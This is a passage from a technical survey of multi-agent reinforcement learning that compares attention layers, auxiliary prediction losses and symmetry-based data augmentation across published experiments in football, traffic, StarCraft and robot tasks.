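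With 80 per cent of the links deleted, a vehicle sharing the road with 16 others still receives $0.2 \times 16 = 3.2$ messages per step on average, and the chance of receiving none is $0.8^{16}$, or about 3 per cent. The result could mean that a few messages are as good as sixteen, or that the vehicles hardly need messages at all. Deleting every link would show which explanation is right, but Wright and Horowitz report no such run.

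### What changed along with attention

The two designs differ in several ways besides attention.

| | Attention policy | Padded MLP |
|---|---|---|
| How vehicles affect one another | One shared rule for all pairs | Separate weights for each slot |
| How a vehicle gets its action | From layers that all vehicles share | From its own output of a central network |
| Number of vehicles | Any | At most 5 or 17 |
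| Order of the list | Irrelevant | Can change the output |
| Value network | Attention, then a maximum | MLP with padding |

Any of these could explain the higher reward. Shared layers, for example, give the policy more training examples per time step. A small MLP that every vehicle applies to its own five numbers would also have this advantage and would work with any number of vehicles. The missing run without links would have been close to such a policy. A comparison with a network that averages the other vehicles' messages would have tested the effect of the attention weights.

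Wright and Horowitz present their method as an alternative to centralised critics and to methods such as QMIX that divide up a team value, but they ran none of these for comparison. The experiment also cannot show whether a relational critic alone would have been enough, because both networks used attention.

### An earlier attention policy

Zambaldi and colleagues put attention in the policy network itself in 2018, in a Box-World policy that controlled a single player. Das, Gervet and colleagues did so with several agents in *TarMAC* (2018), about seven months before Wright and Horowitz (2019). Wright and Horowitz were therefore not the first to propose this, although they wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, they were.

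In TarMAC, each agent sends a message containing a key (which Das and colleagues call a signature) and a value. At the next time step, each agent attends to these messages with its query, as in a transformer. The result feeds into the recurrent network that chooses the agent's action. Training uses a centralised critic. The main difference from the merge policy is that the agents learn what to send, whereas Wright and Horowitz's vehicles pass on their raw observations.

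Das and colleagues also ran the comparison missing from the merge experiment, replacing the attention weights with a plain average and keeping the critic. In one task, four agents had to find coloured shapes in a large image, but each could see only a small patch of it. In the other, four agents had to find a fireplace in a simulated house. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Task | No messages | Averaged messages | Attention |
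|---|---|---|---|
| Small image, all seek red | 95.3 | 99.7 | 99.8 |
| Large image, all seek red | 83.6 | 89.5 | 89.5 |
| Large image, three different colours | 69.1 | 82.4 | 85.8 |
| Fireplace in a house | 62.1 | 64.3 | 68.9 |

Most of the gain on the image tasks came from letting the agents exchange messages. When all four agents had the same goal, attention over the messages did no better than a plain average of them. Attention seemed to help when the agents had different goals, so that a message about something blue mattered to only one of them. But the 3.4-point gain with three colours is barely larger than its standard error over five runs, and the 4.6-point gain in the house is less than twice its standard error. In Iqbal and Sha's critic networks, learned weights similarly mattered most when an agent depended on one particular partner.

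A second round of messages before each action had a clearer effect. In a traffic simulation with up to 20 cars and four junctions, it raised the success rate from 84.6 to 97.1 per cent. Two rounds work much like two stacked attention layers, because a car's second message can include what it learned in the first round. Shrinking the value in each message to a single number hardly reduced the success rate, so the extra round helped more than a larger message would have.

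### Relational layers in both networks

Later systems often followed Wright and Horowitz in using the same kind of layer in actor and critic. Garrido-Lestache Belinchon and Kedziora (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Collaboration with Attention-Based Actor-Critic Policies*, did so for simulated three-a-side football. Their method, Team-Attention-Actor-Critic (TAAC), adds a separate attention layer to the actor of MAAC, which has attention only in its critic. As in the merge policy, a player's own observation does not bypass this layer. They chose this design to make each player rely on information from its teammates.

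TAAC also adds a training objective called conformity loss, which penalises the average similarity between the attention outputs of each pair of players, down to a set minimum. This is meant to push the players into different roles, which can otherwise be difficult with a shared policy, as in the game where two agents must choose different tasks.

The teams trained in four stages, first against opponents that stood still, then against opponents that moved at random, and in the last two stages against earlier versions of themselves. Five TAAC teams then played in a league of 20 against five teams each of PPO, MAAC and a random player. Over 5,000 games, TAAC had the best win rate and rating, with PPO close behind and MAAC far below.

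MAAC learned slowly, so Garrido-Lestache Belinchon and Kedziora did not advance it to the last two stages, and it entered the league without having faced a trained opponent. They acknowledge this and suggest that too little training or poor settings may explain its results. The league results therefore cannot show whether attention should be used in the actor as well as the critic.

The comparison with PPO is fairer, since both methods completed all four stages. It also nearly holds the players' information fixed, though not by design. Each player observes the relative positions of all the other players, the goals and the ball, along with the ball's velocity and the distances to the walls. By subtraction, it could work out nearly everything a teammate observes, so attention gave TAAC's players little new information. However, TAAC also differed from PPO in its critic, its method of computing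 policy updates, and its conformity loss. There is no version of TAAC that lacks only the actor's attention, so its narrow lead over PPO could come from any of these differences.

The measures of teamwork are even less conclusive. TAAC's players kept more passing lines open between them, but MAAC's players passed to each other most often, apparently because the whole team crowded around the ball.

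*It Takes Two to Tangram* (Knaußt, Pompetzki et al., 2026) uses a graph network without attention in both actor and critic. The agents are tangram pieces that must slide across a table into known positions without blocking one another. Each piece adds up messages from the others and from the target positions, and a shared policy then sets its speed and rotation.

Their version of PPO evaluates each piece's action separately, whereas Wright and Horowitz used the joint form, which lets each agent change less as the team grows. The trained policy assembled puzzles in simulation and on a real robot, which moved one piece at a time. Because both networks are relational, this success does not show which of them needs to be relational.

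### Moving one module between actor and critic

Li, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Implicit Coordination Graphs for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, built a single relational module and tried it in each network in turn. A shared encoder first turns each agent's observation into a summary $e_i$. Attention then computes a weight for every pair,

$$M_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_i^\top W_a\, e_j)}{\sum_k \exp(e_i^\top W_a\, e_k)},$$

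and the module treats these weights as the edges of a graph. Messages travel along the edges in two rounds, each of the form

$$H' = \sigma(M H W_c),$$

where the rows of $H$ are the agents' current summaries. A transformer would compute new weights for the second round, but this module uses the same $M$ again. At the end, it adds each agent's original summary back.

In the actor version, the module combines all the agents' observations before the policy chooses the actions, and the critic is a plain MLP. In the critic version, each agent acts on its own observation through a plain policy, and the module only helps estimate values during training. Li and colleagues also trained two designs with plain actors and critics, one receiving only local observations and the other receiving all observations in one long list. All four designs used PPO.

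The table gives win rates for three StarCraft battles and success rates for the traffic simulation, in per cent, averaged over five runs.

| Task | Local actor, plain critic | Local actor, graph critic | Plain actor with all observations | Graph actor with all observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 against 9 marines | 65 | 87 | 42 | 72 |
| 3 stalkers against 5 zealots | 94 | 99 | 0 | 96 |
| 6 hydralisks against 8 zealots | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
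| Traffic, up to 5 cars | 90.2 | 95.6 | 97.7 | 98.1 |
| Traffic, up to 10 cars | 81.3 | 90.8 | 0 | 80.5 |
| Traffic, up to 20 cars | 69.4 | 82.2 | 0 | 22.8 |

The last two columns come close to testing structure alone, since both actors receive every observation and train with a plain critic. The graph actor did better on all six tasks, and on three of them it often succeeded while the plain actor never did. These controls make the comparison better evidence for a relational policy than the merge experiment. However, the actors differ in more than attention, since the graph actor also processes each agent's observation with shared weights.

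Comparing the first two columns isolates the effect of the critic's structure in the same way. The gains are smaller, at most 22 points, but the starting policy is much stronger. The local actor with a graph critic had the best result on four of the six tasks. The graph actor led on the other two, but its lead in light traffic was only 2.5 points. Its 9 per cent win rate with the hydralisks had an uncertainty of 9 points.

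In the heaviest traffic, the graph actor did far worse than a plain local actor, which saw only its immediate surroundings. The graph actor could in principle have ignored the other cars, so it must have failed to learn a policy available to it. One likely reason is that each car had to find what was relevant among up to 20 observations. The graph actor's later layers were also half as wide as the local actor's, so the comparison was not quite even.

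TarMAC scored 84.6 and 97.1 per cent on a traffic task of the same size, which suggests that attention in the policy can handle 20 cars. Its agents had memory, which Li and colleagues' traffic policies lacked. The two papers' scores are not directly comparable, however, because CommNet, an older method, scored 78.9 per cent on this task in one paper and 50.2 per cent in the other.

Li and colleagues also tested the attention weights in the critic version. In the heaviest traffic, giving all agents equal weights reduced success from 82.2 to 72.0 per cent, compared with 69.4 per cent for a plain critic. Keeping the learned weights but replacing the message passing with an MLP gave 70.3 per cent. Most of the module's gain on this task therefore required both parts. In two of Iqbal and Sha's tasks, by contrast, a critic with equal weights did about as well as one with learned weights.

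In another experiment, eight predators chased eight prey on a grid, and a predator that tried to catch prey alone was penalised. Raising the penalty made it harder to discover that hunting in pairs works better, much as the −30 entries in the Climb Game discourage the best joint action. The plain actor with all observations failed to learn under any penalty, and the one with only local observations learned slowly and levelled off below the maximum reward. Policies trained with the module learned quickly and reliably. As the penalty rose, their attention weights shifted towards more distant predators.

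Li and colleagues found that an agent's summary predicted another agent's action better after passing through the module than before. They interpret this as agents learning one another's intentions. A simpler explanation is that the module mixes the other agent's observation into the summary, and that agent's action depends on its observation.

### Removing attention from one network at a time

Li and colleagues never combined a graph actor with a graph critic. Two later studies start from a system with attention in both networks and remove it from one network at a time.

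In *Graph-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Time-Varying Topology*, Xiao, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained wheeled robots to reach separate targets without colliding. Each robot attends only to other robots within communication range. In the actor, the value that robot $j$ sends to robot $i$ depends on their relative position and heading, so the message describes a relation. A separate safety filter replaces any action that would lead to a collision. The table gives the share of 100 test trials in which every robot reached its target, using three distance thresholds for counting a target as reached.

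| Version | Within 1 m | Within 0.8 m | Within 0.3 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention in both networks | 99% | 98% | 95% |
| No attention in the actor | 82% | 75% | 70% |
| No attention in the critic | 84% | 78% | 72% |

Removing attention from either network reduced the success rate by 15 to 25 percentage points. The two removals differed by only two or three trials in a hundred, which could easily be chance. Xiao and colleagues don't report how much results varied between training runs, so even the larger gaps are less certain than 100 trials might suggest.

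The drop from removing the actor's attention is harder to interpret than the drop from removing the critic's. The actor's other inputs are the robot's own motion and its laser distance readings, so without attention it apparently no longer receives its neighbours' exact positions and headings. Part of the actor's drop may come from this missing information.

*Transformer-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Long-Range Interactions* (Sinha, Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2025) studies agents that are the nodes of a network. In one task, an infection spreads along the links, and each node can raise or lower its level of control, such as quarantine, at a cost. In the other, the nodes spread a rumour and pay for advertising. When it acts, a node sees only itself and its direct neighbours, while the critic sees the whole network. The policy and the critic both first apply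 attention along the links and then full self-attention among all the nodes they receive.

With 50 nodes, replacing either the actor or the critic with an MLP reduced performance on both tasks. Replacing the actor reduced it more in the rumour task than in the epidemic task. In the critic, attention along the links alone outperformed an MLP, and adding full self-attention helped further, especially in the rumour task. In that task, the chance of passing on the rumour depends on how many nodes in the whole network have heard it, so a critic benefits from seeing all of them at once.

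The choice of actor mattered most when Sinha and colleagues moved the trained policies to four types of new network without further training. With 100 nodes, the attention actor eliminated the infection on all four types within 50 time steps. The MLP actor took nearly twice as long on three, and on the fourth about 20 per cent of the nodes stayed infected. With 1,000 nodes, the attention actor eliminated the infection on three types and held it to between 10 and 15 per cent of nodes on the fourth. The MLP actor failed to eliminate it on three, with about 30 per cent of nodes infected on the worst. In the rumour task, the MLP actor spread the news about as widely as the attention actor but spent far more on advertising.

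The two actors had the same training, so the difference probably comes from their structure. However, such transfer does not always require a relational actor. The plain policies that Utke and colleagues trained with MARC also transferred to a grid with more fruit.

These results are from the best of ten training runs for each actor, so they show what each design can achieve more than how it usually performs. Sinha and colleagues also do not explain how they fitted nodes with different numbers of neighbours into the MLP's fixed-size input. If they padded or truncated the list of neighbours, as in the merge task, the largest hubs in the 1,000-node networks would have lost the most information. The attention actor also had trouble with hubs, and did worst on the type of network where the largest hubs have far more neighbours than any node it was trained on.

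## Tests of attention against auxiliary losses and data augmentation

Auxiliary losses and data augmentation change what a policy network learns from without changing its structure, so a designer can add either one to a policy with or without attention. In *Agent-Centric Representations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Shang, Espeholt and colleagues (2021) trained policies with attention, an auxiliary loss, both, or neither on the same tasks.

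### Footballers that see the whole pitch

Two of the three tasks use Google Research Football, a simulator in which teams of five play matches of 3,000 frames. A team earns 1 for a goal and loses 1 for conceding one, and the player with the ball earns an extra 0.1 for advancing it. The two opponents are the simulator's built-in team, which follows fixed rules, and a stronger team of networks that learned by playing against itself.

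In the third task, Cleanup, four agents live beside a river and an orchard. Mud collects in the river, and apples grow more slowly as it builds up. An agent earns a reward of 1 for each apple it eats and nothing for cleaning, so the group does well only if some agents leave the apples and clear the mud.

In football, each player's network receives a 72-by-96 map of the entire pitch, which marks the teammates, the opponents, the ball and the player itself. Four successive maps together show how everything is moving. All players share one convolutional network, which turns the maps into a list of features $z_i$ for player $i$. The plain version computes the policy and the value estimate directly from $z_i$. The attention version first combines the features of all the players that the network controls:

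$$\tilde z_i = \text{LN}\Big(z_i + \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j\Big),$$

where $v_j$ is player $j$'s value vector and LN is a normalisation step.

Attention adds no outside information here. The map shows every teammate, so a player could work out each teammate's input from its own. It could even recompute the teammates' features, since all players use the same weights. Any benefit must come from the network's structure. (TAAC's footballers could also see nearly everything, but that comparison changed more than attention.)

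The auxiliary loss trains each player's network to predict that player's own position one step later. One extra output gives a probability for each of the 72 rows of the map and another for each of the 96 columns. With $h_{t+1}$ and $w_{t+1}$ for the true row and column, the loss is

$$L_{aux} = -\log \sigma_h[h_{t+1}] - \log \sigma_w[w_{t+1}].$$

If the network gives the correct row a probability of 0.5 and the correct column 0.25, the loss is $0.69 + 1.39 = 2.08$. A player's next position depends on its speed, its heading and what it is about to do, so Shang and colleagues expected the loss to make the features encode all three.

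### What each addition contributed

Training took 500 million frames against the built-in team, 4.5 billion against the self-play team and 100 million in Cleanup, with three runs of each version. Against the self-play team, only the networks with attention reached a positive average score, and the plain networks kept losing even with the auxiliary loss. The auxiliary loss mostly raised scores and sped up learning in both football tasks, especially for the plain networks.

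Shang and colleagues then held a tournament between teams trained against the self-play opponent, in which each pair of teams played 20 matches. The table gives the teams' estimated Elo ratings, a measure of playing strength best known from chess.

| | Without auxiliary loss | With auxiliary loss |
|---|---|---|
| Without attention | −323 | −420 |
| With attention | 147 | 182 |

The match results support the conclusion that attention helped. The tournament also included two pre-trained versions of each network. Together, the four attention teams won 193 of their 320 matches against the four plain teams and lost about 50.

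The effect of the auxiliary loss is much less clear. When the two attention teams in the table played each other, each won eight matches and four were draws. Between the two plain teams, the one trained with the auxiliary loss won seven matches and lost five, although its overall rating was lower.

The auxiliary loss looks more useful in a public league, where each entry played 300 games against other researchers' teams. Attention with the loss scored 1,992, which put it first at the time, and attention alone scored 1,841. Each entry was a single trained team, so luck in training may explain some of the gap. The league had no plain team trained against the same opponents for comparison.

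Attention and the auxiliary loss can complement each other partly because the loss improves each player's features, while attention makes those features available to the other players. The loss trains the network to predict a player's own next position, which requires little comparison between players. When Shang and colleagues trained networks on that prediction alone, attention gave no significant advantage. A plain network trained with the loss may represent its own player's movement well, but it has no direct access to the features computed for a teammate. The loss raised the attention team's rating and lowered the plain team's, which fits this explanation but is weak evidence for it, since there was only one team per version.

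The loss can also be used to pre-train a network before reinforcement learning, because it requires only recordings of play and no record of the players' actions. Pre-training on about 300,000 frames sped up later learning, most of all in Cleanup and against the built-in team. But in the tournament, where they faced unfamiliar opponents, the pre-trained attention teams had ratings of only 24 and 35, well below those of teams trained from scratch.

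### Where attention did not help

Against the built-in team, the plain networks scored more than the attention networks. Shang and colleagues found that the built-in team has no rule for staying onside, so a learned policy can win the ball by luring that team's players offside. This trick takes little teamwork. The plain team with the auxiliary loss dominated the built-in team but scored only 1,048 in the public league, barely above the built-in team's 1,000. A high score against the built-in team is therefore poor evidence of coordination, but the result shows that attention can be a disadvantage when a simple strategy is enough.

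Attention also lowered performance in an eleven-a-side game in which the network controlled one player at a time and the built-in rules moved the rest. The auxiliary loss still helped a little. If the attention layer relates only the controlled players, as in the team version, then with one controlled player all the attention weight falls on that player. The layer then has no relation to represent and only makes the network harder to train.

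Shang and colleagues found that a loss about all the players did worse against the built-in team than one about a player's own position, in every version they tested. The all-player loss predicted which rows and columns of the map would contain any player, without distinguishing between players. It might seem a better way to teach relations, but they had been concerned that predicting everyone at once could overwhelm learning from reward.

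The crossed design makes this one of the fairest tests of a relational layer, but it doesn't show whether the policy, the value estimate or both need the layer, because both use the attention output. Shang and colleagues also didn't test a plain average of the teammates' features, as Das and colleagues did with messages. Tuning slightly favoured the auxiliary loss, because every version could use the best of three learning rates, but versions with the loss could also use the better of two weights for it.

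### Learning from an expert nearby

In football, the reward eventually shows whether a player's network has responded well to its teammates. Some tasks provide almost no such signal at first. In *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2020) built such a task, in which a beginner shared a small grid with experts and could learn by watching them.

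The grid contains three identical goal tiles, which the agent must visit repeatedly in a fixed but hidden order. It earns 1 for the first tile it reaches and for each correct tile after that, and loses 1.5 for each wrong one. After the first tile, choosing at random between the other two has an expected reward of $0.5 \times 1 - 0.5 \times 1.5 = -0.25$, so a beginner soon learns to stop after one tile. Each agent's colour changes from red towards blue as it earns rewards, so a beginner can see which agents are worth following.

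Beginners trained with ordinary PPO never learned to follow the experts, and every run ended with a reward of at most 1. Ndousse and colleagues explain the difficulty with a simpler example, in which a beginner that has never earned a reward watches an expert open a locked door. The beginner receives no reward for watching, and its critic has learned to predict zero everywhere. The error $\delta$ that drives the actor-critic update is therefore zero, and the weights do not change. An attention layer trained only on reward would have the same problem, because its updates depend on the same $\delta$.

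Ndousse and colleagues added an output that predicts the agent's next view of the grid, $\hat s_{t+1}$, and trained it with the average error

$$L_{aux} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \left|s_{t+1} - \hat s_{t+1}\right|.$$

With the auxiliary loss, an expert's unexpected move produces a prediction error, so the network learns from it even when the reward is zero. The network was an ordinary one with convolutional layers and a recurrent memory. In most of the five runs, the beginner ended up scoring higher than the experts. It waited while an expert tried the tiles and took the penalties, then followed once the order was clear. Agents trained alone with the same loss still stopped after one tile, so the agents needed both the experts and the loss.

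In two larger environments with walls and a single goal, these agents also followed experts they had never met and did better than agents trained to imitate recorded behaviour. But an agent that always trained with experts gradually stopped exploring by itself. Training it alone in three quarters of the later episodes prevented this.

Beginners also learned from experts when the loss made the network reproduce its *current* view instead of predicting what others would do, although their average reward was lower. Reproducing an image requires no knowledge of how the experts behave, so part of the benefit probably came from learning to represent the scene. Results also varied considerably between runs, with some reaching expert level and others learning nothing.

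Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023), in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, moved the game into a three-dimensional world with hills and obstacles. With five goals and either direction around the cycle counted as correct, a random order is correct with probability $2/4! = 1/12$. Their auxiliary loss trains the network to predict where the expert is relative to the agent. They call it an "attention loss", using "attention" in the biological sense, and it is unrelated to attention layers.

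Without this loss, agents scored zero on average over ten runs. They also scored zero when Bhoopchand and colleagues removed the expert or the agent's memory, so the loss was necessary in this task but not sufficient. With all three, the agent could watch one demonstration and repeat the route after the expert had disappeared. In 1,000 trials, every full cycle it completed went in the direction the expert had shown. It copied wrong routes just as readily, because it had trained only with near-perfect experts.

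The expert's true position served only as a training target, so the trained agent needs no special sensor. Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest that the loss might be unnecessary in a simpler environment or with a more powerful learning algorithm.

Both experiments show that giving an agent information about others doesn't help if training doesn't teach it to use that information, and that an auxiliary loss can teach this when reward alone does not. Neither experiment compared the auxiliary loss with a relational layer, so they don't show that the loss is better than attention.

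### Adding random groups to attention

*Randomized Entity-wise Factorization for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Iqbal, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2020) added an objective to a version of QMIX whose agents already used attention. The objective encourages the network to recognise situations in which most entities don't matter. For example, when a footballer breaks through the defence, only the goalkeeper stands in the way, whether the match is five-a-side or eleven-a-side.

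Their method, REFIL, splits all the entities into two random groups for each training episode. Attention masks then produce two extra value estimates for each agent. One uses only the entities in its own group, $Q_{in}$, and the other uses only those outside it, $Q_{out}$. A QMIX-style mixing network $g$ combines them all into another estimate of the team's value:

$$Q_{aux} = g\big(Q^1_{in}, \dots, Q^n_{in},\; Q^1_{out}, \dots, Q^n_{out}\big).$$

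Sometimes the attacker and the goalkeeper land in one group and everyone else in the other. The attacker's $Q_{in}$ then describes the breakaway by itself, and the network can reuse what it learns in matches with different players elsewhere on the pitch. Both team estimates have to match the same target, and the total loss is

$$L = (1-\lambda)L_Q + \lambda L_{aux}.$$

When the agents act, there are no groups, and each agent attends to everything it can see.

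Iqbal and colleagues tested REFIL on StarCraft battles between teams of three to eight units, with the number and types of units changing between battles. It outperformed the same attention network without the extra objective in all three sets of battles, over six runs each. A network that averaged the entities instead of attending to them also did poorly, although it had about as many parameters. These results are better evidence for learned attention weights than the football experiment, and they also show that the extra objective can improve on attention alone.

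The objective works only when added to the standard loss. At $\lambda = 1$, the network trained solely on the random groups and learned almost nothing. Iqbal and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between training and acting, because agents use their full view when they act. The method also depends on the mixing network. With VDN, which sums the agents' values instead, adding the random groups made performance worse than attention alone, probably because a fixed sum cannot reflect how each group's importance changes with the situation.

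A simpler game tested whether the groups need to be random. Eight agents, divided into two teams, had to gather in the same cell as their teammates, so each agent could ignore the other team. Using the true teams as the groups gave no significant advantage over attention without the objective. Random groups did better, and random subsets of the true teams did best. Knowing which agents were relevant therefore helped only when training also exposed the network to many small combinations of agents. Supplying a correct but fixed graph may miss that benefit.

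### Predicting what teammates will do

Agents have more reason to predict each other's behaviour when they cannot see one another. *Predictive Auxiliary Learning for Belief-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Katz and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that have limited vision and exchange messages with their teammates. In its method, BEPAL, one attention module weights the objects that an agent sees, another weights the messages, and a recurrent memory combines the results over time. During training, extra outputs use this memory to predict the movements and future rewards of all the agents. BEPAL discards these outputs after training.

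Huang and colleagues removed the predictions but kept the rest of the system. One task was football, with three attackers against a defender and a goalkeeper. In the other, five predators had up to 40 steps to find one stationary prey on a grid with obstacles.

| Version | Football attacks that scored | Steps to finish the hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both predictions | 83.64% | 22.21 |
| Movement only | 72.97% | 24.52 |
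| Rewards only | 19.14% | 36.86 |
| Neither | 8.35% | 39.37 |

Without the prediction objectives, the attention policy rarely scored and the predators used nearly all the time available. Predicting movement accounted for most of the improvement. Predicting rewards probably added less because, as Huang and colleagues point out, the critic already learns to do something similar. The prediction objectives slowed early learning and added about 8 per cent to the computing time.

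Shang and colleagues found that a loss about all the players did worse than one about a single player, which seems to conflict with these results. One possible reason is that their footballers saw the whole pitch, so the features did not have to reconstruct anything hidden. An agent with limited vision can predict a distant teammate's movement only by keeping what it learned from earlier messages, which it also needs for coordination. Another possible reason is that BEPAL's predictions distinguish one agent from another, whereas the football loss required predicting only which rows and columns would contain a player.

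Huang and colleagues did not test their losses on a network without attention, but their comparison with earlier methods provides partial evidence. On an empty 20-by-20 grid with a limit of 80 steps, TarMAC, which has attention but no prediction loss, needed 79.94 steps on average. BAMS, which processes its observations with convolutions and learns to estimate where the other agents are, needed 53.79, and BEPAL needed 43.77. The methods differ in other ways, but a prediction loss seems to have mattered more than attention in this task.

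### Teaching a symmetry by rotation

The two-vehicle example showed that training on reordered data can lead to the same solution as an equal-weights rule. *ESP* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to rotations. It rotates all the positions in a recorded step by, say, 90 degrees and rotates the actions to match, so that a move east becomes a move north. The reward stays the same. If the task is symmetric, the rotated step is as valid as the original and requires no further simulation.

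Rotated steps can disrupt PPO because they distort the ratio between an action's new and old probabilities. Suppose an untrained policy gives the move east a probability of 0.5 in the original scene, but gives the move north only 0.05 in the rotated scene. The ratio is then 0.1, far outside PPO's usual range, before any learning has taken place. Yu and colleagues therefore add a consistency loss with one part for the policy and one for the value estimate:

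$$S_\pi = \text{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(K_g a \mid L_g s)\,\big\|\,\pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big], \qquad S_V = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(V(s) - V(L_g s)\big)^2\Big].$$

Here $L_g$ rotates the state and $K_g$ rotates the action. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions agree.

The table gives the average reward over ten runs with MAPPO. In formation change, eight robots start in a square and must swap sides without colliding.

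| Task | Training steps | MAPPO | MAPPO with ESP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-prey | 3 million | 32.5 | 59.5 |
| Covering landmarks | 3 million | −127.0 | −110.2 |
| Formation change | 1 million | 140.6 | 170.9 |

In predator-prey, ESP mostly helped MADDPG learn faster. It raised the reward from 56.8 to 80.7 after 500,000 steps, but only from 85.4 to 87.1 after 3 million. In formation change, MADDPG failed with or without ESP, so the extra data could not make up for an algorithm that was unsuited to the task.

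In further tests on the landmark task, the rotated data and the consistency loss each helped alone and worked best together. Using several rotations instead of one added little, but combining rotations with reflections helped more. Small physical robots came within five centimetres of each other in 2.2 per cent of states when using a policy trained with ESP, compared with 5.8 per cent without ESP.

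Yu and colleagues also compared teaching a network the symmetry through training with building it into the network's layers. In their task, drones on a grid must trap poachers, with one drone hovering overhead while another helps from the side. Both methods used PPO and the same kind of message-passing network, but one added ESP and the other used layers designed to respect the rotations exactly. The two performed comparably over ten runs, so this experiment does not support the paper's conclusion that ESP outperforms built-in designs.

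The comparison covers only one task because the design with built-in symmetry needs a grid and image-like observations, while ESP also works with continuous positions and ordinary networks. If a task is only partly symmetric, a designer can reduce the weight of the consistency loss to limit the harm from wrongly assuming full symmetry, but still has to know the symmetry in advance.

### Reordering a team of robots

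*MASkillBlender* (Hu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses data augmentation to teach its model that identical robots are interchangeable. The training used teams of two or three simulated humanoids that could already walk, reach and squat. All robots share one policy, which combines these skills using each robot's own observations. A centralised critic, an MLP, receives the state of the whole team. The method adds copies of each training batch with the robots listed in every other possible order.

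| Task | Success with reordered copies | Success without |
|---|---|---|
| Two robots carry a large box | 100% | 6% |
| Two robots push a heavy box | 86% | 76% |
| Three robots walk to separate targets | 100% | 86% |

The gap in the carrying task looks especially large because success required the box to end within 0.1 metres of its target. The average error was 0.18 metres without the copies and 0.016 with them. Hu and colleagues trained each version only twice per task and tested the best policy 50 times, so the exact sizes of these gaps are uncertain.

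Hu and colleagues also prove that a reordered sample gives the same policy gradient as the original. All robots share one policy, so reordering them only changes the order in which their action probabilities are multiplied, and the joint probability stays the same. The team reward doesn't depend on the order either. The authors present this as a guarantee that training on reordered samples does not push the policy in a wrong direction.

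But the proof also implies that the copies give the policy no new information. The benefit probably comes through the critic, an MLP that does not automatically treat the robots as interchangeable. A permutation-invariant critic like Liu and colleagues' would not need the copies, though Hu and colleagues did not try one. A shared policy does not, however, automatically treat a rotated scene like the original, so ESP's rotated copies can improve the actor as well as the critic.

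Hu and colleagues also compared their method with a transformer policy, TeamHOI, which succeeded in 96 per cent of carrying trials and 78 per cent of pushing trials but failed to learn the walking task. The transformer's entities are parts of a single robot's observation, and its training added a reward for human-like movement, so the comparison does not test attention between agents against augmentation.

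Data augmentation is easiest when a symmetry involves few transformations. There are four quarter-turn rotations, two ways to list two robots and six ways to list three, so training can cover all of them. A team of 100 agents has about $9 \times 10^{157}$ orderings, so training can include only a tiny fraction of them. This may be why reordered data barely improved the MLP critic in the tests by Liu and colleagues.
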